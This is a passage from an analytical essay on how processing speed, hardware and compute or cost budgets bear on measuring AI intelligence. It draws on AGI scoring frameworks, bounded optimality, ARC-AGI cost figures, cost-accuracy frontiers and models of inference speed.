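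It is hard to believe that these two improvements are equally large gains in intelligence. Long-term memory could let the model learn from its experience, whereas on the faster chip it would give the same answers, mistakes included. The theory that speed is the basis of g does not justify treating them as equal, because the mechanism it proposes for people is missing in language models. A person working slowly through an argument may lose track of it, but the text a language model is working on does not fade over time. The faster chip would therefore not improve the model's reasoning on an untimed test.

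A provider could, however, keep the waiting time the same and let the model write ten times as many tokens. The model's answers might then improve, and it might solve some problems it had failed before. The improvement would come from the additional thinking that the chip allows in the same time.

### Whether the processor is part of the mind

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or actuators, the parts through which a system acts on the world. A processor carries out the model's computation, so its closest human equivalent is the brain, not a sensor or actuator. Psychologists don't subtract the contribution of the nerve cells when they measure a person's processing speed. By the same reasoning, the speed of the chip would count as part of the machine's mind.

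The comparison fails because a person's reasoning, memory and speed all come from one brain that cannot be swapped for another, so a test of the person tests all of them together. Copies of the same model can run on many different chips, some faster than others. If the chip is part of the mind, one model has many minds of different intelligence, even though they all know the same things and reason in the same way. This is acceptable if the AGI score belongs to a running system on a stated machine, but Hendrycks and colleagues report their scores under the names GPT-4 and GPT-5 without describing the hardware.

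Some subtests fit the stated aim poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues relate Pointer Fluency to the human ability called movement time, which resembles the motor skills they exclude. They let the AI use a virtual mouse, so the test does not require a body, but a slow connection between the model and the browser could still make the model lose the point.

Their rule about unnecessary thinking is a more plausible measure of intelligence. Suppose one model writes 2,000 tokens before it computes 9 × 10 × 11 and another writes five. At 100 tokens a second, the first takes 20 seconds and the second takes 0.05 seconds. The difference comes from the models, because the first misjudges how much thought the problem needs. A faster chip would shorten the delay without correcting that misjudgement, so counting tokens would reveal it more reliably than timing the response.

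### Criticism of the Speed component

CHC theory includes speed, but that does not settle how much speed should count in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, separates the theory, which psychologists developed for people, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations and recommend reporting the ten scores as well as the total.

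In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving speed the same weight as memory. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience, however fast it is. He says speed affects efficiency but does not create new abilities. In people, processing speed is also less closely related to general intelligence (g) than fluid reasoning is. His example of a better weighting gives Speed 6 percent and Reasoning 14 percent.

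Reynolds's argument about memory is strong, but his weights have the same problem as the ones he criticises. They rest largely on correlations among people, and if human speed is a sign of a shared biological cause, those correlations support a weight of 6 percent no more than one of 10 percent. He presents his weights as provisional and proposes replacing them when researchers can impair one ability of an AI system at a time and measure the effect on the others.

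Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects instead to adding the scores up, because strength in one component can then hide a severe weakness in another. He uses a generalised mean, in which each of the n scores s is raised to a power p before averaging:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root of the product, and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58 percent and its geometric mean at 16 percent. The geometric mean is so much lower mainly because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

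This method could make speed more important than it is in the original framework. Suppose a system scores 100 percent on every component except Speed, where it scores 30 percent, as GPT-5 does. With equal weights, its overall score would be 93 using an ordinary average, 89 using the geometric mean and 81 using the harmonic mean. With Reynolds's weights, it would be about 96. Its slowness therefore lowers its score by between 4 and 19 points, depending on the weights and the type of average, and evidence about human intelligence can't show which to use.

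### Speed in other definitions of AGI

Speed appears in what may be the earliest definition of AGI. In 1997, Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in "complexity and speed" and can do work that would otherwise need people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) quote his definition in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. However, their framework, written at Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties that include perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition but not speed.

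Their reason is that speed is only partly cognitive. How quickly a system solves a problem depends on its strategies and how well it connects the problem with what it knows, but also on the hardware and the network. They still recommend measuring response speed across all the faculties, because a correct response is often useless if it comes too late. A self-driving car must recognise a hazard in time to avoid it. Even when a task isn't urgent, a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

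This treatment avoids the main difficulty of the faster-chip case. A new chip would improve the system's response times but not its scores for reasoning and memory, at least on tests without time limits, so readers could see what had improved. But an evaluator would still have to decide how long to let the system work on each test, and that can affect the other scores.

Google DeepMind's earlier framework does not make speed a separate dimension either. *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), grades systems by performance, generality and autonomy. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Speed is also missing from the six principles for defining AGI in "Levels of AGI", as listed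 by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It can still affect a system's level through the choice of tasks, because a percentile among people who worked against a clock partly measures speed.

Shane Legg co-wrote both frameworks. Their treatment of speed is consistent with his earlier measure with Hutter, in which the environment does not change until the agent acts, although the 2026 framework treats speed as important in practice and the measure did not.

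### Thought that comes too late

The self-driving car illustrates a general argument for the speed view that does not depend on human test scores. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that thinking is not practical intelligence if it always comes too late. An animal that works out how to escape from a predator an hour after the attack has a correct solution that it cannot use. If all its thinking is this late, it behaves no better than an animal that does not think.

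The argument applies even to a system that makes no mistakes. Suppose a controller needs ten minutes to work out the best response to a situation that changes every minute. Each response is perfect for the conditions when the controller started, but those conditions are gone by the time it finishes. A test would reveal this problem only if the environment kept changing while the controller worked, instead of pausing for it.

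One reply is that the failure depends on how well the controller suits its surroundings. If the situation changed only once an hour, the same controller would perform well. Nothing in the controller would have changed, so it seems odd to say that it had become more intelligent. On this reply, the controller in the first case was an intelligent system given an unsuitable job.

A defender of Dennett's argument can accept that practical intelligence depends on surroundings. It may be like camouflage, which an animal has only relative to a background. The concept is still useful, because people usually know where they want to use a system. Calling the slow controller intelligent would not help anyone who needed a decision within a minute.

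The argument shows that practical intelligence can require a minimum speed, but not that faster is always more intelligent. Once a response comes in time, making it a hundred times faster may add nothing. The minimum also depends on the task. A car may have to react in a fraction of a second, whereas a mathematician working on an open problem has no comparable deadline. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a minimum, which they set at the average human speed. That is a reasonable standard for AI that works alongside people, but it may be too slow for defending a computer network and needlessly fast for planning a research programme.

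### Faster minds and better minds

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks much better than a human does, and not only because it is faster.

Extreme cases make speed look like a form of intelligence. A mind that worked a thousand times faster than Andrew Wiles, but otherwise in the same way, could do his seven years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem in about two and a half days. A mind a million times faster than a human's could do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. People who met such a mind would probably regard it as far more intelligent than themselves, even if a person could have had every one of its ideas.

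The AGI score would not reflect this advantage, because it gives no credit for speed beyond the human average. The score tests whether a system has reached human level, so this cap is a result of its limited purpose more than a mistake.

Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality can also be used against the speed view, since it implies that a faster mind need not be a better one. Someone who holds the solvability view can say that the accelerated Wiles has the same mathematical ability as the original and can do more work per day. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up the rest of the world, including the clinical trials that a new drug needs.

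This reply works best for a mind with unlimited time. People have perhaps 50 years of working life, so no individual could finish a problem that would take them 500 years of continuous thought. A mind that was a thousand times faster but otherwise the same would need six months. For thinkers with a finite lifespan, a large enough difference in speed affects which problems they can solve at all, and how much it does so depends on how much time each of them has.

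## The view that capability is always relative to a budget

On the budget view, every claim about capability is relative to some limit, such as two minutes, $100 or a working life of 50 years, even if nobody states it. "System B can prove the theorem" is short for something like "System B can prove the theorem within a day on this machine". Asking whether B can prove it without setting a limit is like asking whether a car can reach the next city without saying how much petrol it has. Computer scientists made this idea precise long before reasoning models existed.

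### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the difference between choosing the right action and choosing it in time. They call a system calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that was best when it started thinking. A chess program can have this property and still be useless, because it may take 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

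Their alternative separates the program l from the machine M that runs it. Together, the program and the machine determine what the agent does at every moment in an environment E, including the moments when it is still thinking and does nothing. V(l, M, E) is the value of everything that happens as a result. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would achieve a higher value on the same machine:

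l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run

A program with fixed settings on a stated machine is a single agent in Legg and Hutter's sense, unlike a reasoning model with an adjustable token budget.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the deadline is 4 seconds, the best program runs the 2-second procedure, because the other two would not finish in time. If the deadline is 8 seconds, it runs the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the 7-second procedure alone.

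Suppose the deadline is 4 seconds again but the machine is twice as fast. All three procedures finish in time, and the one that takes longest becomes the best choice. A faster machine can therefore change which procedure is best, so a ranking of procedures that leaves out the machine is incomplete.

Bounded optimality describes how well a program uses its machine, not how much the program can do. The best possible program for a pocket calculator is bounded-optimal but cannot prove difficult theorems. The relevant quantity for comparing capability is the value V, stated along with the program, the machine and the environment.

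### Forgiving a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality is too demanding for most purposes, since a program that wastes one percent of its time may fail the test. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser, asymptotic version. Let kM be a machine that is k times as fast as M. A program l qualifies if there is some constant k for which

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every other program l′ and every n above some n₀

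Here n measures how complex the environment is, and V* is the program's worst result at that level of complexity. In words, the program would match or beat every rival if it ran on a machine k times as fast as theirs, and the same k must be enough however complex the environment becomes.

Part of the hardware argument holds under this definition. System B took about 1,280 times as long as System A to find the proof. Suppose B takes 1,280 times as long on every problem, and A's method is the best possible. B would match A on a machine 1,280 times as fast, so B meets the definition despite being slower. But if B is slow because it tries every possibility, no constant speed-up is enough, so B does not meet it. Resources remain part of the definition in both cases, because it always compares programs on stated machines.

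The growth condition that helped the solvability view also excludes exhaustive search, but its standard is absolute, while Russell and Subramanian's is relative to the best available method. Under their definition, a method that takes n³ steps fails if another needs only n², and an exponential method passes if nothing better exists.

They also explain why they speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time. The two are equivalent for an ordinary problem with no deadline, but not when timing matters, because a program that decides for itself when to stop may not use the extra time. They could instead slow down the entire environment, but they consider that less realistic. The solvability view's advice to wait longer therefore works only if the environment does not change in the meantime.

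Russell and Subramanian would accept a program "unless k were enormous", but their definition sets no limit on k. A program that needs a machine a trillion times faster than any in existence therefore satisfies the definition, although nobody could use the program. Anyone applying the definition still has to choose a practical limit.

### A test for agents of any speed

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, criticise Legg and Hutter's measure for leaving out physical time. They ask how a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They also raise the objection about exhaustive search.

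A fixed limit in seconds would favour agents that work at that pace. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a single test for machines, people and animals, which they call an anytime test. An examiner could stop it at any moment and still get an estimate, which would be more reliable the longer the test ran.

Including time in the score creates new ways to cheat. If the examiner adds up the rewards, a fast agent that is barely better than chance can win by acting millions of times. If the examiner averages them, an agent can act at random until it is ahead and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe deal with this by using environments in which random behaviour earns zero on average, and by discarding an agent's later rewards if it stops acting. For example, if an agent makes 20 moves in the first 30 seconds of a one-minute session and then does nothing, only the first 10 moves count.

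The test works as follows:

1. The first environment is as simple as possible and lasts one microsecond.
2. The agent acts as often as it can until the time runs out, and the examiner records its average reward.
3. A positive reward makes the next environment more complex, and a negative one makes it simpler.
4. Each environment lasts one and a half times as long as the one before.
5. When the examiner stops the test, the score is the average of all the recorded rewards.

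A person who needs a second for each action would earn nothing in about the first 35 environments, because each ends too soon. Those environments take only three seconds in total, but their zeros still count towards the average. If the person earns 0.5 in every later environment and a very fast machine earns 0.5 in all of them, the person's score would be about 0.13 after six minutes, 0.21 after a day and 0.27 after a year, while the machine's would stay at 0.5. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are right that speed matters less in a longer test, but with these settings its effect shrinks very slowly.

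Starting at one second instead of one microsecond would remove most of the penalty for slowness, and the examiner may change the starting values when something is known about the agent. A second version of the test counts actions instead of seconds, so slowness does not lower the agent's score, although the examiner has to wait. The two versions could rank a slow, careful agent very differently, and the mathematics does not determine which one measures intelligence.

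### One model, two scores

The question became practical in December 2024, when ARC Prize, a foundation started by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet introduced this collection of visual puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

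ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3-preview's results on 100 semi-private tasks, which the foundation does not publish but does send to companies' models. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation tested the model at two settings, 6 attempts per task and 1,024. The model scored 75.7 percent with 6 attempts, at $26 and 1.3 minutes per task, and 87.5 percent with 1,024, at $4,560 and 13.8 minutes per task.

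| | 6 attempts per task | 1,024 attempts per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% | 1.16 |
| Tokens, all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion | 170 |
| Cost, all 100 tasks | $2,680 | $456,000 | 170 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes | 10.6 |
| Tokens per attempt | About 56,000 | About 56,000 | 1 |

The second setting used about 170 times as many tokens and cost about 170 times as much, but took less than 11 times as long. The last row of the table, which follows from the others, suggests that the model made more attempts side by side, as in the earlier worked example with 64, rather than thinking for longer in each one. ARC Prize does not explain why the wait still grew, but perhaps the hardware could not run all 1,024 attempts at once.

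Cost and latency are therefore different budgets and can lead to different conclusions about the same model. o3-preview solved 75.7 percent of tasks for a user who could spend $100 on each, and 87.5 percent for a user who could wait 15 minutes per task and had no concern about money. The 12 or so additional tasks cost about $453,000, or nearly $40,000 each, whereas ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

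ARC Prize's public leaderboard capped spending at $10,000 per run, so the cheaper result took first place and the more accurate one did not qualify. In the same announcement, the foundation required reported results to include efficiency, because the inference budget had become variable. It chose cost as a first approximation and said the industry still had to find the best measure. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, a review published about six months later, argues more bluntly that a score without a cost is "marketing, not science", because developers can buy extra accuracy.

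Other entries face a much tighter limit. An earlier edition of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits competitors on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, to $50 of computing for 120 tasks. At about 42 cents a task, this is roughly one eleven-thousandth of the per-task cost of o3-preview's higher score.

### The same run at different prices

ARC Prize has twice revised its cost figures for the same o3-preview run. OpenAI had not published a price for the model, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a similar one. It used the price of OpenAI's o1-pro in March 2025 and the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025.

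Published estimates of o3's cost per task vary widely. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that Chollet's early 2025 figures were about $30 for the cheaper setting and $3,000 for the more expensive one. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) puts them at $200 and $20,000. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* gives a possible figure of $30,000 for the expensive setting and quotes Knoop, who calls the o1-pro price a proxy. Estimates for the expensive setting range from $3,000 to $30,000 a task, even though they cover the same set of answers and the same 57 million tokens per task.

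ARC Prize appears not to have updated one row of its table in the latest revision. The row lists 111 million tokens and a cost of $66,772 for the 6-attempt setting on 400 public tasks, which is about $600 per million tokens instead of $80. This makes a public task look more than six times as expensive as a semi-private one, $167 against $26, although the model used fewer tokens per task on the public set.

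### Counting actions instead of seconds

The score on ARC Prize's newest test depends on how many actions the player takes, a unit that does not vary with prices. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The games are turn-based, so nothing happens while the player thinks.

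*VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives this formula for each level that the AI completes:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took. To set the human standard, h, the foundation ranks the first-time players who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the upper-median player, for example the third-best of five. An AI that needs twice as many actions as this player gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Without the square, an AI that needed twice as many actions would get 50 percent, which the foundation considered too generous. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

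The foundation also stops the AI when it has taken five times the human number of actions. This limits the cost of the test, which can reach tens of thousands of dollars for one model. The cutoff has little effect on the score because a level completed at that point would earn only about 4 percent.

Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count as actions. A model that chose the same actions would therefore get the same score if it ran on a faster chip or thought for a week before each one. The foundation says it uses action efficiency as a single proxy for data, time, compute and risk. This is convincing for data and risk, since every action reveals something about the game and may lead to a loss, but less so for time and compute, because an agent can save actions by reasoning at length about what each one would do. *ARC-AGI-3* keeps cost as a separate axis on its leaderboard,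 which makes this trade-off visible.

A faster chip can also affect the score indirectly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes two conditions for running ARC-AGI-3. In the Kaggle competition, a system has a single graphics processor for nine hours and no internet connection. Systems that use commercial models on the public games have no such limit. Within the nine hours, a faster processor would let the agent reason more before each action, so it might need fewer actions.

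### Comparing agents at the same cost

Budgets also matter to researchers who have no interest in saving money. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) examined agents with some of the best reported results on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming tasks. These agents had elaborate designs in which they ran their own code, reflected on their errors, or explored several solutions before choosing one. Their developers attributed the high scores to these designs, but the agents also called the language model many times, and repeated calls alone can raise a score.

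Kapoor and colleagues compared them with much simpler strategies. "Retry" reruns the model, up to five times, whenever its program fails the example tests supplied with the task. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random with each attempt. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones only after a failure.

The warming strategy was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB, two of those agents, cost over 50 percent more, and a third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. Without this comparison, a researcher might have concluded that reflection or debugging made the agents better programmers. The experiment shows that a higher score is weak evidence for a better design if the agent made far more attempts. It does not prove that these techniques are useless, and Kapoor and colleagues say they may help on harder tasks.

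People who hold this view recommend plotting accuracy against cost. A system is on the cost-accuracy frontier (also called the Pareto frontier) if no other system is both cheaper and more accurate. ARC Prize's mid-2025 review gives an example using ARC-AGI-1 results. The models in that example are now old, but the same method applies to newer ones.

| System | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier of these five? |
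|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | Yes |
| o3-pro (high) | 59.3% | $4.16 | No, o3 is cheaper and scores higher |
| o4-mini (high) | 58.7% | $0.41 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 40.0% | $0.37 | Yes, unless users can mix systems |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.04 | Yes |

The exception for mixing comes from a refinement that Kapoor and colleagues use. Someone who sends each task at random to one of two systems can get any combination of average cost and expected score on the straight line between them. Sending 89 percent of tasks to o4-mini and 11 percent to Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost about 37 cents on average, the same as Claude Sonnet 4, but the expected score would be about 56 percent, compared with Sonnet 4's 40 percent.

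Higher spending often brings no benefit. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) measured the accuracy and cost of agents on nine benchmarks, and the most expensive model was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, cite an audit that found agent evaluations often omit the cost and details of the software around the model, which are needed for such comparisons.

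### Whether cost measures ability or pricing

The changing cost of the o3-preview run points to a serious problem with setting budgets in money. A price depends on the provider's profit margin, its discounts and the age of its chips, and also on how much work the model needs to do. If a company halves its prices, its model can solve twice as many tasks for the same money, but it would be strange to say that the model has become more capable.

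Kapoor and colleagues reply that researchers and developers use evaluations for different purposes. A researcher wants to know whether a change in a model's design or training improved it. For this purpose they advise against dollar costs, because the measurement would change over time and favour companies that can run models cheaply. But a developer choosing a model for a product should look at today's price. If the price falls, the right choice may change, and the evaluation should reflect that.

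Substitutes for price can mislead a buyer. Mistral promoted one of its models with a chart that used active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token, in place of cost. On that chart, the older Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

The cost of a system also depends on how people use it. NovelQA, a test of questions about novels, gives the model a whole book and all the questions at once, so the model processes the book only once. Real users tend to ask one question at a time. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving the model the whole book with using software to retrieve the relevant passages first. Retrieval cost half as much in the test's setup, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately.

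They recommend publishing input and output token counts alongside the cost, so that anyone can recalculate it at current prices. ARC Prize could make its revisions because it had recorded the token counts.

Token counts cannot simply replace prices, however. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the horizontal axis showed tokens, but in only one when it showed dollars, because the model used few tokens but each was expensive. A large model also does more computation per token than a small one, so a limit of 100,000 tokens gives it a bigger budget in arithmetic operations. Counting those operations would be fairer, but outsiders often can't because they don't know how many parameters a commercial model has.

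The objection therefore applies to dollars as a measure of ability, but not to budgets in general. A buyer can state the budget in dollars, and a researcher can state it in operations or tokens. Their rankings may differ because they are answering different questions.

### Whether any budget is neutral

A more general difficulty is that every budget favours some systems over others. Suppose System C scores 60 percent at $1 a task and 70 percent at $100, while System D scores 40 percent at $1 and 90 percent at $100. An evaluator will conclude that C is more capable if the limit is $1, but that D is more capable if it is $100. If nothing about the systems determines the right limit, the evaluator seems to decide the result by choosing the limit.

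Human performance doesn't settle what the budget should be. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and ARC Prize paid them about $5. Even the cheaper setting of o3-preview took longer and cost more, so neither of its scores would count under this budget. Human wages also differ between countries, and a company that wants to know whether a system can find a new drug has no reason to limit the system to one chemist's budget.

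The usual reply is to measure performance at many budgets and publish the whole curve. ARC Prize does a version of this on its leaderboard, where a line connects each model's results at different levels of reasoning. Nobody has to choose the right budget in advance, and readers can look up the score at the limit that applies to them. People who hold the solvability view would look mainly at how high the curve eventually rises, while those who hold the speed view would look mainly at how high it is near the start.

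Russell and Subramanian's theory gives this reply a mathematical basis. They define a program's performance profile as the quality of the answer it would return if interrupted at time t. If one program's profile is at least as high as another's at every t, the first program has at least as much value whatever the probability of each deadline, so the two can be ranked without choosing a budget.

They also show that a single program can do well under every deadline if it runs on a somewhat faster machine. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and returns the best answer completed so far. Running the earlier programs first at most doubles the total time, and a deadline that falls between two steps can add another factor of two. In the simplest case, a machine four times as fast is therefore enough to match a program designed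 for the actual deadline.

When two curves cross, as those of C and D do, ranking the systems overall requires deciding how much each budget matters. With equal weight on $1 and $100, both systems average 65 percent. Slightly more weight on $1 puts C ahead, and slightly more on $100 puts D ahead. Someone who holds the budget view can accept this, because they never claimed that one ranking holds under all conditions. But to replace each curve with a single number, they would have to choose how to weight the budgets, which they can avoid by reporting the whole curve.

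The evaluator also has to choose what the horizontal axis measures. Between its two settings, o3-preview gained about 5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in cost, but about 11 for every tenfold increase in time. The same answers make the model look much more responsive to a larger budget when the budget is measured in time. Two settings are also too few to show the shape of the curve, or how o3-preview would have scored with 100,000 attempts per task.

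## Whether better hardware makes slow systems fast

A system that exceeds a budget today may fit within it next year, because chips improve and prices fall. The forecasting form of the hardware argument depends on this. Its first premise, that slow systems will soon be fast, can mean three different things:

- The same model will run faster.
- The same score will become cheaper, possibly with a different model.
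- The newest and most capable systems will respond sooner than today's.

These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support another. A cheaper successor does not make the old model faster, and may be no faster itself if it costs less only because it makes fewer attempts in parallel.

### One model on different machines

The speed of a single model already varies a great deal between providers. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures commercial AI services, bases the speed targets in its hardware test on the service levels providers offer. The targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and they range from 100 to 2,000 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek V4 Pro would take nearly 17 minutes to produce a 20,000-token answer at its slowest target speed and less than two minutes at its fastest.

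Differences in response speed don't measure progress in chips, because providers also choose how many users share a machine. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists two runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same prompt length. On Nvidia's B300 chip with one request at a time, the first token arrived after 0.35 seconds and the rest followed at 216 tokens a second. On the B200 with 64 requests at a time, the figures were 4.25 seconds and 40 tokens a second. A 1,000-token answer would take about 5 seconds in the first run and 29 in the second, but the runs differ in both chip and load. *Beyond Benchmarks* showed in tests of WiNGPT-2.7 that load alone can have a large effect.

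Erdil isolates the effect of the chip by calculating the highest speed at which each of three generations of Nvidia hardware could run the same model, Llama 3 70B, if cost did not matter.

| Chip | Highest speed for one user | Chips needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 105 tokens a second | 102 |
| A100 | 132 tokens a second | 32 |
| H100 | 152 tokens a second | 24 |

Over two generations, the highest speed rose by 45 percent, while the number of chips needed to reach it fell by three-quarters. Newer chips made the fastest service much easier to provide but not much faster. Erdil finds that speed at a fixed cost per token rises by around 25 percent with each generation. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take a little over ten generations. The figures come from a theoretical model and stop at the H100, and Erdil leaves open whether later chips follow the same trend.

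Software can matter as much as the chip. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes hardware as improving performance in yearly jumps and software as improving it continuously in between. Speculative decoding, the drafting technique, roughly doubled the speed of Llama 3.1 405B in Erdil's calculations, a larger gain than the two generations of chips in the table achieved. It leaves the probabilities of the text unchanged, so the gain comes from running the same model faster.

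Providers also rarely run a model as fast as they could. Erdil calculates that H100 chips could generate up to 122 tokens a second for one user of Llama 3.1 405B, but that the best commercial compromise between speed and price is about 61. A customer willing to pay more may therefore halve the wait without any new hardware. But once a provider runs the model at full speed, it cannot repeat this gain.

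### Why adding chips eventually slows a model down

A single chip has to read the whole model from memory for every token. Several chips can divide the reading between them, but they then have to exchange partial results at every layer, one of the successive stages of the model's calculation. Each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the time per token is

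time per token = M / N + c × (√N − 1)

where M is the time one chip needs to read the model, N is the number of chips, and c depends on the number of exchanges and how long each step of an exchange takes. For Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, with one byte per parameter, M is about 21.2 milliseconds. The model has 80 layers with four exchanges in each, so with Erdil's estimate of 2 microseconds per exchange, c is 0.64 milliseconds.

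| Chips | Reading | Communication | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 ms | 0 | 21.2 ms | 47 |
| 4 | 5.3 ms | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms | 168 |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 3.2 ms | 308 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.8 ms | 208 |
| 256 | 0.1 ms | 9.6 ms | 9.7 ms | 103 |

Going from one chip to 16 makes the language model more than six times as fast, but going from 16 to 256 cuts its speed to a third. In Erdil's full model, which includes the delay in starting each calculation and the network's limited capacity, speed peaks at 152 tokens a second with 24 H100s.

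In the simplified model, a chip that read its memory twice as fast but communicated no faster would raise the highest speed from 308 to about 409 tokens a second, a gain of one third. Halving the communication time instead would raise it to about 470. Doubling the speed would require both changes.

Some designs avoid part of this problem. Liu and colleagues recommend that hardware designers work on fast sequential processors that move less data, and give Cerebras as an example. Its chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has very fast on-chip memory. The service level of 2,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b also shows that Erdil's figures are not an upper limit for every model and machine.

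Developers can also reduce communication by designing the model differently. Google's PaLM models, for example, run two parts of each layer at the same time, which can reduce the exchanges from four per layer to two. In the simplified model, this has the same effect as halving the communication time. But developers normally have to choose this design before training, so it doesn't speed up an existing model.

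### Problems that more processors cannot speed up

Even with perfect communication between chips, some calculations have to happen in order. Liu and colleagues use a definition from complexity theory. A problem is parallel if a number of simple processing units polynomial in its size can solve it in a number of rounds that grows as a power of the logarithm of its size. For example, a machine with enough processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 500,000 results in pairs, and so on.

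Extra processors are of little use for running Rule 110, a simple simulation, because each step depends on the last. The simulation starts with a row of cells that are either on or off. Eight rules determine the state of each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Finding the state of a cell in the millionth row generally requires calculating the rows before it. Complexity theorists have not proved that there is no shortcut, but most believe there is none.

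Liu and colleagues argue that several practical problems are inherently serial, including predicting the motion of many interacting particles, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions. If they are right, solving these problems in general takes a long chain of dependent steps. A single pass through a standard language model contains only a fixed number of steps, but the model can take more by writing out its reasoning. Some developers hope to avoid writing one token at a time by using diffusion models, which start with noise and refine the whole output over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a network of fixed depth can't solve inherently serial problems in general, however many passes it makes.

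This theory doesn't rule out speeding up individual tasks. It describes the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method may still work for most cases in practice. A parallel method may also find an approximate answer that is good enough. The theory gives a minimum number of steps, and a particular model can take far more. If System B used 1.28 million tokens for its proof, most of them may have been mistakes and repetitions.

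The world's supply of AI computing is growing much faster than the speed of a single chain of dependent steps. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of installed chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year. This allows more users to run agents, or each user to make more attempts at once, but it doesn't make a chain of a million dependent steps finish sooner.

### The same score for less money

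The evidence that a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper is much stronger. In the best-known example, ARC Prize announced in December 2025 that it had verified a score of 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 per task. A year earlier, o3-preview had scored 88 percent at an estimated $4,500 per task. ARC Prize described the change as a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency, in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

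Cheaper tokens do not explain this fall. The estimate for o3-preview is based on a price of $80 per million tokens, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $168 per million output tokens. At that price, $11.64 buys about 69,000 tokens, whereas o3-preview used 57 million per task. Input tokens are cheaper, at $21 per million, but even if all the money had been spent on them, GPT-5.2 Pro would have used only about a hundredth as many tokens as o3-preview.

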